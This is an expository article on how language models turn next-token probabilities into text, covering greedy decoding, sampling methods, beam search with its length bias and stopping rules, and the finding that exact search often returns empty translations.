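# Beam search and contrastive search in language models: how they choose text, what they cost, and what they show about a model's ability

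## How a language model's probabilities become text

A language model takes in some text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. A separate procedure, called a decoding method, uses those probabilities to produce text. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, call decoding methods the bridge between a next-token predictor and a text generator. The simplest decoding methods follow a single continuation from beginning to end. Beam search and contrastive search are decoding methods that compare several continuations before choosing one, which takes more computation.

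### Tokens, forward passes and the generation loop

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, often with the neighboring space attached. Most English words are single tokens because English makes up so much of the training text, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, including three in "Energieinhalt". Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary.

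In one run over its input, called a forward pass, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the input "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution.

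To produce text, the decoding method picks one token, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. If it picks "all", the next forward pass covers "So long and thanks for all" and gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The loop continues until the method picks an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. Models that generate text from left to right in this way are called autoregressive, and according to Jurafsky and Martin they are the most common kind in use today. The same loop answers questions. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" is part of the input, to "Darwin". Every token picked, good or bad, affects all the distributions that follow.

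A simple version of this loop would process the whole text again to add each token, repeating much of the work. Transformers, the most widely used type of network for language models, avoid this with a key-value cache. Each layer of a transformer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and uses the results to weight their values. In a left-to-right model, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the machine can store and reuse them. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) divides generation into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, and the work grows with the square of the prompt's length because the network compares each token with all the earlier ones. During decode, each step computes vectors only for the new token and reads the rest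 from the cache. The cache reduces computation but uses more memory. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, note that it can become the main memory bottleneck when texts are long. A method that pursues several continuations at once has to store separate entries wherever they differ.

### The probability of a whole text

Comparing continuations requires a score for a stretch of text, and the next-token probabilities supply one. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For a prompt x and a continuation of T tokens, y₁ to y_T:

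P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, uses the sentence "she went home" as an example. Its probability is the product of four probabilities: "she" at the start, "went" after "she", "home" after "she went", and an end symbol after "she went home". The end symbol distinguishes the complete text "she went home" from longer texts that begin with the same words.

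No factor can exceed 1, so the product never grows as the text gets longer, and it soon becomes tiny. Jurafsky and Martin use a very simple model, built from word counts in restaurant queries, to calculate the probability of "I want English food" and get 0.000031. A text of 400 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, which is called numerical underflow, and the program could then no longer compare such long texts by probability.

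Programs therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the 400-token text scores 400 × ln 0.1, or about −921, which any computer can handle. The ranking stays the same because a larger probability always has a larger logarithm. The scores are never positive, and the best is the one closest to zero.

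### Greedy decoding and a toy model

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It involves no chance, so the same model with the same input always returns the same text. It also takes little compute, at one forward pass per token. However, it doesn't account for how each token affects the ones that can follow. A toy model that writes texts of exactly two tokens shows the consequence and is small enough to check by hand. The first token is "red" or "old", and the probabilities of the second depend on the first.

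| First token | Second token | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| red (0.55) | car (0.40) | 0.2200 |
| red (0.55) | house (0.35) | 0.1925 |
| red (0.55) | door (0.25) | 0.1375 |
| old (0.45) | town (0.90) | 0.4050 |
| old (0.45) | man (0.10) | 0.0450 |

Greedy decoding chooses "red" (0.55) over "old" (0.45), then adds "car", the most probable token after "red". The probability of "red car" is 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. The text "old town" is almost twice as probable, at 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405, but greedy decoding misses it because it discards "old" before running the forward pass that would compute the probability of "town". Beam search that keeps two partial texts finds "old town".

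The same thing can happen in the middle of a text. The textbook chapter *Beam Search* gives an example with the tokens A, B, C and an end token, in which the greedy choice at every step produces a text with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Choosing the second most probable token at the second step changes the distributions after it, and one resulting text has a higher probability, 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054, because its third token has probability 0.6 instead of 0.4.

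Researchers disagree about how widely greedy decoding is used. Jurafsky and Martin write that it isn't used with large language models in practice, because its text is generic and often repetitive. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) calls it widely used and cites Google's technical report on its Gemini models. Both claims can be right, because repetition matters much more in a story or a conversation than in a short answer to a test question.

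### Why no one can check every text

With only five possible texts, you can find the most probable one by comparing their probabilities. With a vocabulary of V tokens and texts of up to T tokens, there are roughly V^T possible texts (slightly fewer, because nothing can follow an end token). For a vocabulary of 10,000 and a length of ten tokens, both small by current standards, *Beam Search* gives 10,000¹⁰ = 10⁴⁰ texts. A machine that scored a billion billion of them per second would need about 300 trillion years. Greedy decoding compares only 10,000 tokens at each of ten steps, or 100,000 options in all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a length of 100 tokens, the number of possible texts rises to 10⁵⁰⁰.

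The most probable complete text is the mode of the model's distribution. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) describes finding it as intractable for transformers, which is why people approximate it, usually with beam search. This is true in general, but Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), cited by Welleck and colleagues, found the exact mode for machine translation models. A search can do this without scoring every text because adding tokens never raises a text's probability. Once a partial text is less probable than the best complete text found so far, none of its continuations can be the mode, so the search can skip them all. How much this helps depends on how quickly the search finds a complete text with high probability.

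In statistical machine translation, as Neubig explains, "decoding" meant this kind of search for the most probable sentence. The name goes back to Warren Weaver, who likened translation to deciphering a code. The word now covers any way of producing text from the probabilities, including methods that don't look for the most probable text.

### Sampling, temperature and truncation

In sampling, the program draws each token at random according to its probability. Sampling from the toy model returns "old town" in 40.5 percent of runs, "red car" in 22 percent, and occasionally "old man". The idea dates back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the most common family of methods for large language models.

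Sampling from the unmodified distribution works badly, though. At any given point, tens of thousands of tokens in a real vocabulary make little sense. Each has a very low probability, but together they have enough to affect the text, and Holtzman and colleagues blame this "unreliable tail" for the incoherence of purely sampled text. If the tail held 5 percent of the probability at every step, a text of 100 tokens would have a chance of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, of containing no token from it. A single odd token can make the rest of the text go wrong, because it becomes part of the input for every later token.

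Temperature is the usual remedy. The program divides every logit by a number τ before applying softmax. A τ below 1 widens the gaps between the logits and so favors tokens that were already probable, while a τ above 1 flattens the distribution. For the four-word example, Jurafsky and Martin give these values:

| Token | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
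| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

As τ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, not a search for the most probable text. In the toy model, the chance of getting "old town" falls from 40.5 percent at τ = 1 to about 12 percent at τ = 0.1, and it vanishes as τ nears 0, because the low temperature affects the choice between "red" and "old" before the probability of "town" has any effect.

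Top-k sampling cuts off the tail instead. The program keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws one of them. Holtzman and colleagues observe that some contexts have a flat distribution, with tens or hundreds of reasonable next tokens, while in others one or a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. Because k is fixed, it can be too small for the first kind of context, which removes good options, or too large for the second, which admits bad ones.

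Their alternative is nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, rescales their probabilities and draws from that set, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step. In the toy model, top-k sampling with k = 2 drops "door" after "red", although its probability is 0.25, and keeps "man" after "old", at 0.10. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps all three tokens after "red", because "car" and "house" together reach only 0.75, and keeps only "town" after "old". In Holtzman and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the set tended to range from one token to about a thousand.

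### Deterministic searches with a sampling label

Beam search and contrastive search, in their standard forms, are deterministic searches. They compare candidates by a score and keep the best, with no random draw. Shi and colleagues group them with greedy decoding as deterministic methods and put temperature, top-k and top-p sampling in a separate, stochastic group. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides them the same way. Both searches are still often listed, loosely, as "sampling strategies". Lecture slides from the University of Washington place greedy decoding and beam search under the question of how to sample from token distributions, and another lecture from the same university has the entry "Beam Search (Greedy sampling)".

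The habit may come from the controls that users see. In 2024, Shi and colleagues noted that the programming interfaces for ChatGPT and GPT-4 offered only temperature and top-p, so for many developers, choosing a decoding method meant choosing sampling settings.

A deterministic method need not maximize probability. Wang and colleagues define deterministic methods as those that select the most probable continuation, which fits greedy decoding and, approximately, beam search. The definition fits contrastive search poorly, because that method subtracts a penalty for similarity to earlier text and can therefore pass over the most probable token. Contrastive search is still repeatable, like beam search. With the same model and settings, running either method a hundred times on one question gives the same answer every time, whereas a hundred sampled answers may differ, and some may be right while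 others are wrong.

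## Beam search step by step

Beam search builds several texts side by side. At every step it extends each partial text by one token, keeps the b most probable results, where b is the beam width, and drops the rest. With b = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding.

### From speech recognition to translation

Beam search comes from speech recognition. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a series of systems for understanding spoken sentences. The work was part of a five-year program whose goals included handling a 1,000-word vocabulary and getting the meaning wrong less than 10 percent of the time. One system, Dragon, stored all the sentences it could recognize as paths through a network and compared every path with the sound. According to Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Dragon was more accurate than the system before it but 5 to 10 times slower.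 Lowerre's doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes a successor that followed only a few paths in parallel. At each decision point, Harpy kept the best path and what Reddy calls a "beam of near-miss alternatives" around it, and it never went back to the paths it dropped. On a task with 1,011 words, it got 3 percent of the words and 5 percent of the meanings wrong.

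Many statistical machine translation systems later used variants of beam search (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020, *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*), and neural systems adopted it from them. Dragon's approach doesn't work for neural models, because the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. Two partial texts that end in the same word therefore can't share the rest of the search.

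Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used a simple beam search to translate from English to French. They measured quality in BLEU, a score of up to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. Five networks working together scored 33.00 with a beam width of 1 (greedy decoding), 34.50 with a width of 2 and 34.81 with a width of 12. Widening the beam from 1 to 2 therefore added 1.5 points, while widening it from 2 to 12 added only 0.31. An established statistical system scored 33.30, which was higher than the five networks with greedy decoding but lower than the same networks with beam search. A single network with a width of 12 scored 30.59, although it needed more computation than the five networks with a width of 2.

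### The algorithm

The version that Sutskever and colleagues describe sets texts aside as they finish. It works like this:

1. Start with one partial text, the prompt alone, and give it a score of 0.
2. Run a forward pass for each partial text in the beam to get its next-token probabilities.
3. Extend each partial text by every token in the vocabulary. The score of each extension is the score of the partial text plus the log probability of the new token.
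4. Rank all the extensions together. Move those that finish with an end token to a list of finished texts, and keep the b best unfinished ones as the new beam.
5. Check the stopping rule. If the search should go on, return to step 2.
6. Return the finished text with the best score.

With a beam width b of 5 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, step 3 produces 160,000 extensions, most of which have no chance of being kept. Each partial text has only one extension that ends it, so at most b extensions are finished texts, and the best 2b always include at least b unfinished ones. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) notes that programs fill the beam from these 2b extensions in practice. The forward passes in step 2 account for most of the extra computation.

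The toy model from the previous section shows the difference from greedy decoding. Its texts are all two tokens long, so they all finish at the second step. With b = 2, the search runs as follows, using natural logarithms:

| Step | Candidate | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | −0.60 | kept |
| 1 | old | −0.80 | kept |
| 2 | old town | −0.80 − 0.11 = −0.90 | returned |
| 2 | red car | −0.60 − 0.92 = −1.51 | second |
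| 2 | red house | −0.60 − 1.05 = −1.65 | dropped |
| 2 | red door | −0.60 − 1.39 = −1.98 | dropped |
| 2 | old man | −0.80 − 2.30 = −3.10 | dropped |

The scores come from unrounded logarithms, so some sums look off by 0.01. A score of −0.90 corresponds to a probability of 0.405. Beam search finds "old town" because it keeps "old" for one more step.

The same search can miss the most probable text in a slightly larger model. Suppose there are three possible first tokens, "red" (0.45), "old" (0.28) and "new" (0.27), and that "year" follows "new" with probability 0.98. The probabilities after "red" and "old" stay as they were. The most probable text is now "new year", at 0.27 × 0.98 = 0.265. With b = 2, the search keeps "red" and "old", drops "new" and returns "old town", at 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.252. With b = 3, it would find "new year", but it could fail in the same way in a model with more first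 tokens.

Meister and colleagues therefore stress that beam search has no formal guarantee of finding the most probable text, or even of coming close. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, explain that a text survives only if its running score stays competitive at every step. A text with an improbable token can survive if its score is still among the b best, but it is eliminated the first time its score falls outside the top b, however probable the rest of the text would have been.

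### Why the scores favor short texts

Each new token adds zero or a negative number to a text's score, which stops changing once the text is finished. For example, a finished text of two tokens, each with probability 0.3, scores 2 × ln 0.3 = −2.41, while one of six tokens, each with probability 0.6, scores 6 × ln 0.6 = −3.06. The short text wins even though each of its tokens is only half as probable.

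The effect is large in practice. In *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) translated Chinese to English with a beam width of 5 and no length correction, and the output was only 87 percent as long as the reference translations. The translations probably left out some of the source text. Wider beams make the problem worse because they reach end tokens sooner.

The simplest correction divides a text's score by its number of tokens, which gives the average log probability per token. In the example above, the short text then scores −1.20 and the long one −0.51, so the long one wins. Yang and colleagues call this the most widely used method, since there is nothing to tune. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, started with it too but got better results from a formula of adjustable strength:

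score(Y) = log P(Y | X) / lp(Y), where lp(Y) = (5 + |Y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α

Here X is the source sentence, Y is the translation and |Y| is its length in tokens. When α is 0, the divisor lp(Y) is always 1 and the score is the plain log probability. As α grows, longer texts get a larger divisor, which moves their negative scores closer to zero. The 5 reduces how much each token changes the divisor in very short texts.

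Suppose a translation of 4 tokens has a log probability of −4.0 and a translation of 10 tokens has −5.0. The winner depends on α:

| α | 4 tokens | 10 tokens | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | −5.00 | short |
| 0.2 | −3.69 | −4.16 | short |
| 0.6 | −3.14 | −2.89 | long |
| 1 | −2.67 | −2.00 | long |

The two translations tie at an α of about 0.44. The model's probabilities are the same in every row, so the choice between the translations depends only on α, which someone has to tune.

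Wu and colleagues also added a coverage penalty, which lowers the score of a translation that fails to cover words in the source sentence. On English to French, their model scored 30.3 BLEU with neither correction, up to 31.2 with length normalization alone, and 31.4 with a small amount of both. Using both at full strength lowered the score to 27.2. When they trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using a reward for translation quality, the corrections added only about 0.2 points. They suggest that the model had by then learned to translate the whole sentence. If so, length normalization partly makes up for a fault in the model's probabilities.

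Software libraries often call the exponent a "length penalty", which is misleading. Because the scores are negative, dividing them by length raised to a positive exponent favors longer sequences. The textbook chapter *Beam Search* uses an exponent of 0.75 and wrongly describes this as penalizing long sequences. The documentation for OpenVINO, a toolkit for running neural networks, correctly states that a positive length penalty promotes longer texts.

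### When to stop

Step 5 of the algorithm does not specify when to stop, and the choice of stopping rule can change the output. Suppose that b = 2, that two finished texts have scores of −2.0 and −2.5, and that the best unfinished text has a score of −1.8. A program that stops as soon as it has b finished texts returns the one with a score of −2.0. If the unfinished text would have finished with a score of −1.9, the program misses a higher-scoring text whose beginning was already in the beam.

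*When to Finish?* (Huang, Zhao and Ma, 2018) proposed a rule that avoids this. The search continues until the best unfinished text scores no higher than the best finished one. Adding tokens can never raise a text's log probability, so at that point no unfinished text in the beam can beat the best finished one. A text that the search dropped earlier might still have scored higher. At the time, the translation toolkit OpenNMT stopped when the top-ranked text of the current step was finished, and returned that text. With a beam width of 10, this took about three to five more steps than the new rule. It could also return a worse text, because the program kept no record of better ones that had finished earlier.

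Length normalization breaks the guarantee because a text's average can improve as it gets longer. An unfinished text with a total of −3.0 after three tokens has an average of −1.0. If the next token adds −0.2, the average rises to −3.2 / 4 = −0.8, so a text that is behind can still catch up. Yang and colleagues therefore set a maximum length. Since the total can't rise, a text with a total of −10 and a limit of 50 tokens can never have an average above −10 / 50 = −0.2. The search can safely stop once a finished text's average matches the highest average that the best text in the beam could reach. Changing only the stopping rule raised the BLEU score of length-normalized search from 34.07 to 35.00 on their test set. Huang and colleagues replace normalization with a fixed reward for each token up to an expected length, which they estimate from the length of the source sentence. Because the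 remaining reward has a known upper limit, their guarantee holds again.

Implementations also differ in what they do with finished texts. Kasai and colleagues found that much research assumed one version of beam search while popular libraries ran another. In the version that the research assumed, which they call vanilla, finished texts stay in the beam, take up places there and can still drop out, and the search ends when all b texts in the beam are finished. In the libraries' version, "first come, first served", finished texts leave the beam and the search ends when there are b of them. The beam width then controls both how many texts the search follows and how soon it stops. To separate the two, Kasai and colleagues added a patience factor p, so that the search stops after p × b finished texts. They compared the versions on translation, scored by a trained model called COMET, and on news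 summaries, scored by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries:

| Method | English to Polish (COMET) | XSum summaries (ROUGE-L) | CNN/Daily Mail summaries (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.0 | 34.3 | 30.7 |
| Vanilla | 52.7 | 33.1 | 28.0 |
| First come, first served | 52.1 | 34.4 | 30.3 |
| The same, with patience factor | 53.0 | 35.4 | 31.2 |

The patience factor was 2 for translation, which lengthens the search, and 0.5 for summaries, which shortens it. Kasai and colleagues suspect that stopping early suits summaries because they should be concise. With the same model and width, one version of beam search does worse than greedy decoding on the XSum articles and another does better, so a claim that beam search helps or hurts on a task means little unless it names the version.

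Users of current libraries also choose when the search stops. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a widely used open-source library, lists three settings. The search can end once there are b finished texts, once a better text is very unlikely, or only when a better text is impossible. The second is the default.

The word "width" can be confusing because a beam can be limited by score instead of by the number of texts. Wu and colleagues typically kept 8 to 12 partial texts, but they also discarded finished texts that scored more than 3.0 below the best one so far. This ended the search sooner and made it 30 to 40 percent faster on ordinary processors. They called the margin of 3.0 the "beamsize", and Yang and colleagues later listed Google's system as having a beam size of 3, apparently mistaking the margin for a number of texts.

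### Why the surviving texts are often near-copies

Beam search ends with several texts, although most programs output only the best. The others are useful when one answer isn't enough. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses all the final texts as candidate programs for a coding task. But the final texts are often almost identical. In *Diverse Beam Search*, Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that image captions from beam search were near-duplicates, with small variations toward the end.

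This happens because extensions of one strong partial text can fill the whole beam. Suppose that b = 2 and the beam holds two partial texts, with scores of −1.0 and −3.0. The first text's two best next tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, which gives scores of −1.69 and −2.20. The second text's best next token has a probability of 0.9, but the resulting score is still only −3.11. Beam search therefore keeps two extensions of the first text, and no later step can bring the second back. As this repeats, the texts in the beam come to differ only in their last few tokens. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) points out that standard beam search scores every candidate individually, so a near-copy of a good text counts as much as a good text of a different kind. The paper's method instead scores the set of kept texts as a whole.

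Near-copies are useful in some research. Cooper and colleagues measure how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data with small changes. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B model gives the exact text a probability of 0.143, and adding two slightly altered versions brings the total to 0.358. Estimating such a total reliably by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. Beam search finds many of the probable near-copies in one run, and adding up their probabilities gives a lower bound on the total with about as much computation as 20 samples.

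### Diverse beam search, beam sampling and stochastic beam search

Vijayakumar and colleagues' diverse beam search divides the beam into groups, each of which runs its own smaller beam search. The groups take turns at every step. The first group searches as usual, and each later group adds a dissimilarity term that lowers the scores of candidates resembling earlier groups' choices. In the simplest form, this term subtracts a fixed amount λ from a token's score for each time an earlier group has picked that token at the same step.

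In the original toy model, with two groups of one text each and λ set to 0.5, the first group picks "red" and continues to "red car", as greedy decoding does. For the second group, the penalty lowers the score of "red" from −0.60 to −1.10, so it picks "old" at −0.80 and continues to "old town". If λ were below 0.2, both groups would start with "red". Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well on most tasks, while much higher values led to ungrammatical text. Since the first group has no penalty, the best result is never less probable than that of an ordinary beam search with the width of one group.

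Beam sampling draws the partial texts it keeps at random according to their probabilities, whereas ordinary beam search always keeps the top b. Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies* lists a combination of this kind as "beam-search multinomial sampling". The output varies from run to run, but texts don't appear in proportion to the model's probabilities. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) explains that an improbable partial text must be drawn again at every step. If its chance is one in ten each time, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving three draws, even if the model assigns probability 1 to its continuation after the first.

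Their own method, stochastic beam search, draws b different complete texts by sampling without replacement, which means that each draw follows the model's probabilities among the texts that remain. Ordinary sampling often repeats texts when a few of them hold most of the probability. In the toy model, two independent draws give the same text 27 percent of the time.

In principle, the method adds random noise, known as Gumbel noise, to the log probability of each complete text. The noise is −ln(−ln U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each text. The text with the highest noisy score is a correct random sample, so "old town" comes first in 40.5 percent of runs. The b texts with the highest noisy scores are a correct sample without replacement. No program can do this directly for a real model, because there are far too many texts to list.

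Kool and colleagues found a way to draw the noise during the search. They define the noisy score of a partial text as the highest noisy score of any complete text that begins with it. When the program extends a partial text, it draws noisy scores for the extensions so that the highest equals the score of the partial text. An improbable beginning that draws a high score therefore passes it on to one of its extensions and doesn't need another high draw at every step. The program keeps the b highest noisy scores at each step, as in ordinary beam search, but this pruning never removes a partial text that leads to one of the b complete texts with the highest noisy scores. Every partial text that leads to one of those b texts scores at least as high as that text, and every other partial text scores lower than all b. The resulting texts are always different, though they can be near-copies if the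 model puts most of its probability on similar texts.

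## Why more probable text is not always better text

A search for the most probable text can fail in two ways. It makes a search error when it returns a less probable text, as greedy decoding did in the toy model when it returned "red car" instead of "old town". A model error occurs when the most probable text is itself bad. A better search can't fix this, because the fault lies in the model's probabilities. Wider beams make fewer search errors, so they should improve the output if the model gives its highest probabilities to good texts. In neural machine translation, however, researchers found that wider beams often made the output worse.

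### Wider beams and worse translations

In the statistical translation systems that came before neural ones, a wider beam usually gave better translations, with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles tested this in neural systems for eight language pairs in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017). In almost every case, quality fell once the beam grew past a certain width. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Dividing each translation's score by its length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still fell beyond that. Koehn and Knowles attributed the drop mainly to shorter translations.

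Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, went up to a width of 1,000 with a Russian-to-English model. They also tried adding a fixed reward to the score for each token, tuned separately for each width:

| Beam width | BLEU | Length relative to reference | BLEU with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.5 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 0.86 | 26.6 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 | 26.5 |
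| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.7 |

With a beam width of 1,000 and no correction, 37.3 percent of the translations were empty, containing only the end token. Even a beam this wide covers a tiny part of the possible translations, so the experiment couldn't show which one was most probable under the model.

### How exact search found the mode

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the model's most probable translation of each of the 2,169 sentences in an English-to-German test set. Their method first runs an ordinary beam search and uses the probability of the result as a lower bound. It then searches the possible translations depth first, following one beginning as far as it can before trying the next. When the probability of a partial translation falls below the bound, the method skips all its continuations. When it finds a more probable complete translation,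 it raises the bound.

The larger toy model from the previous section, with the first tokens "red" (0.45), "old" (0.28) and "new" (0.27), shows how this works. Beam search with b = 2 returned "old town", at 0.252, and missed "new year", at 0.265. An exact search starts with 0.252 as its bound. It tries "red" and drops all three texts that begin with it, because the most probable one, "red car", reaches only 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. It follows "new", because 0.27 is above the bound, and finds "new year". If "new" had a probability of 0.25, which is below the bound, the search could skip it without running the next forward pass.

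With a real vocabulary, exact search is feasible only if the bound is high enough to rule out nearly everything. Stahlberg and Byrne's program tries the end token first at every step, so the first complete text it scores is the empty translation. This was often more probable than the beam search result, which raised the bound early. The search was therefore fast because the model gave empty translations too much probability, the same error that ruined the output. When they required a minimum length, the search became so slow that they gave up on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor.

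| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, b = 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation (the mode) was empty. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower, and it still missed the mode for 53.6 percent of sentences. Among source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always empty. In other networks, the share of empty modes ranged from 47.7 percent for an older recurrent network to 25.8 percent for a larger, carefully tuned transformer. Better models seem to make this error less often, but it is still common.

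An empty translation can be more probable than a good one. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, so that its total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at the first step, the empty translation is more probable. Greedy decoding would never choose it, and beam search would drop it at the first step unless the beam was wide enough to include such an improbable token. In one of Murray and Chiang's examples, the empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step.

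### Length bias

Murray and Chiang attribute the problem to label bias, which affects models that assign probabilities one token at a time. The probabilities of all the continuations of any beginning must add up to 1, so a model that gives a beginning too much probability can't correct this later. In their example, a model translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word. The first word could be "a" or "an", and the available nouns are "helicopter", "chopper", "whirlybird" and "autogyro". Suppose that "a" gets 0.6 and "an" gets 0.4. The 0.6 is split equally among the three nouns that can follow "a", so each of those translations gets 0.2, while "an autogyro" gets the whole 0.4 and becomes the most probable translation. The end token is an extreme case because nothing can follow it, so its probability is never divided.

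If this explanation is right, correcting the length should remove most of the damage from wide beams. It did in the Russian-to-English experiment, where the reward per token kept BLEU at 25.7 or above at every width. Results from a small English-to-French model also support the explanation. The model's translations were slightly too long at a width of 10, and BLEU stayed at about 26 up to a width of 100. BLEU fell to 24.3 at a width of 200, where the translations were 8 percent too short.

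In a stricter test, Stahlberg and Byrne forced exact search to return translations of the same length as those from beam search. Both methods then scored 37.0 BLEU, so finding the most probable translation of a given length neither helped nor hurt the score. When exact search had to match the length of the human reference instead, it scored 37.9. These figures cover only the 48 percent of test sentences on which the constrained search was fast enough. On the same sentences, exact search with length normalization scored 36.4, a little below plain beam search. Length bias therefore explains most, but not all, of the loss.

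### Copied training text

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found one reason for this in the training data. In 1.1 to 2.0 percent of the sentence pairs in two standard collections, the translation was mostly a copy of the source sentence. A model trained on these pairs learns that copying is unlikely to start, but the paper reports that after about three copied tokens it is almost certain to continue.

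A copy can therefore be very probable even if its first token isn't. Suppose the first token of a 20-token copy has a probability of 0.01 and the other 19 have 0.99 each. The whole copy then has a probability of about 0.008, ten times that of the 20-token translation above. Length normalization doesn't help, because both texts have the same length. A narrow beam avoids the copy by dropping its first token.

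If this explanation is right, wide beams should copy more and clean data should remove the harm. Ott and colleagues confirmed both. Their English-to-French model copied the source in 2.6 percent of cases with greedy decoding and 3.5 percent with a width of 20. They then trained models on a small collection without copies and replaced some translations with copies at random. Replacing 1 percent lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at a width of 20. When they replaced 10 percent, the score fell by more than half at every width except 1. Without added copies, BLEU rose as the beam got wider. On the full data, filtering out bad training pairs and blocking copies during the search removed most of the loss. Ott and colleagues present copying as only a partial cause, which fits the length results. Empty translations and copies both begin with one improbable token and then lose little or no further probability.

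### A mode that holds little of the probability

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) question whether it is worth searching for the mode, the most probable text, which is the goal of maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. When a model spreads its probability over a huge number of texts, the mode may be both rare and unlike the rest. This can happen even when the model is accurate. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads in a row. But the probability of that result is about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, and nearly every real series has about 60 heads.

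On this view, random samples should resemble human translations even where the most probable one doesn't. Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. The samples came close to human translations in length, word frequency and word order, whereas beam search results were usually shorter and differed more. The models spread probability over a great many translations. The distinct translations among the 1,000 samples together held only 7 to 9 percent of the probability on average for English and German news, and less than 1 percent for the other two languages. An empty translation can therefore be the most probable single text even though the model rarely produces it. For most sentences, it didn't appear in the samples at all, and where it did, it appeared 1.2 times on average.

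The model may still be partly at fault. For English-to-German news, individual samples scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to reference translations, while beam search results scored 34.9. Ott and colleagues had also found that two samples from their English-to-French model resembled each other much less (28.6 BLEU) than two human translations did (44.5). They concluded that the model spreads its probability too widely. The disagreement is about how much of the spread is the model's error and how much comes from the task, since most sentences have many good translations. Eikema and Aziz propose choosing the sample most similar to the others. This method, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, uses the whole distribution and is unlikely to choose an odd text such as the empty one.

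### Evenly spread information

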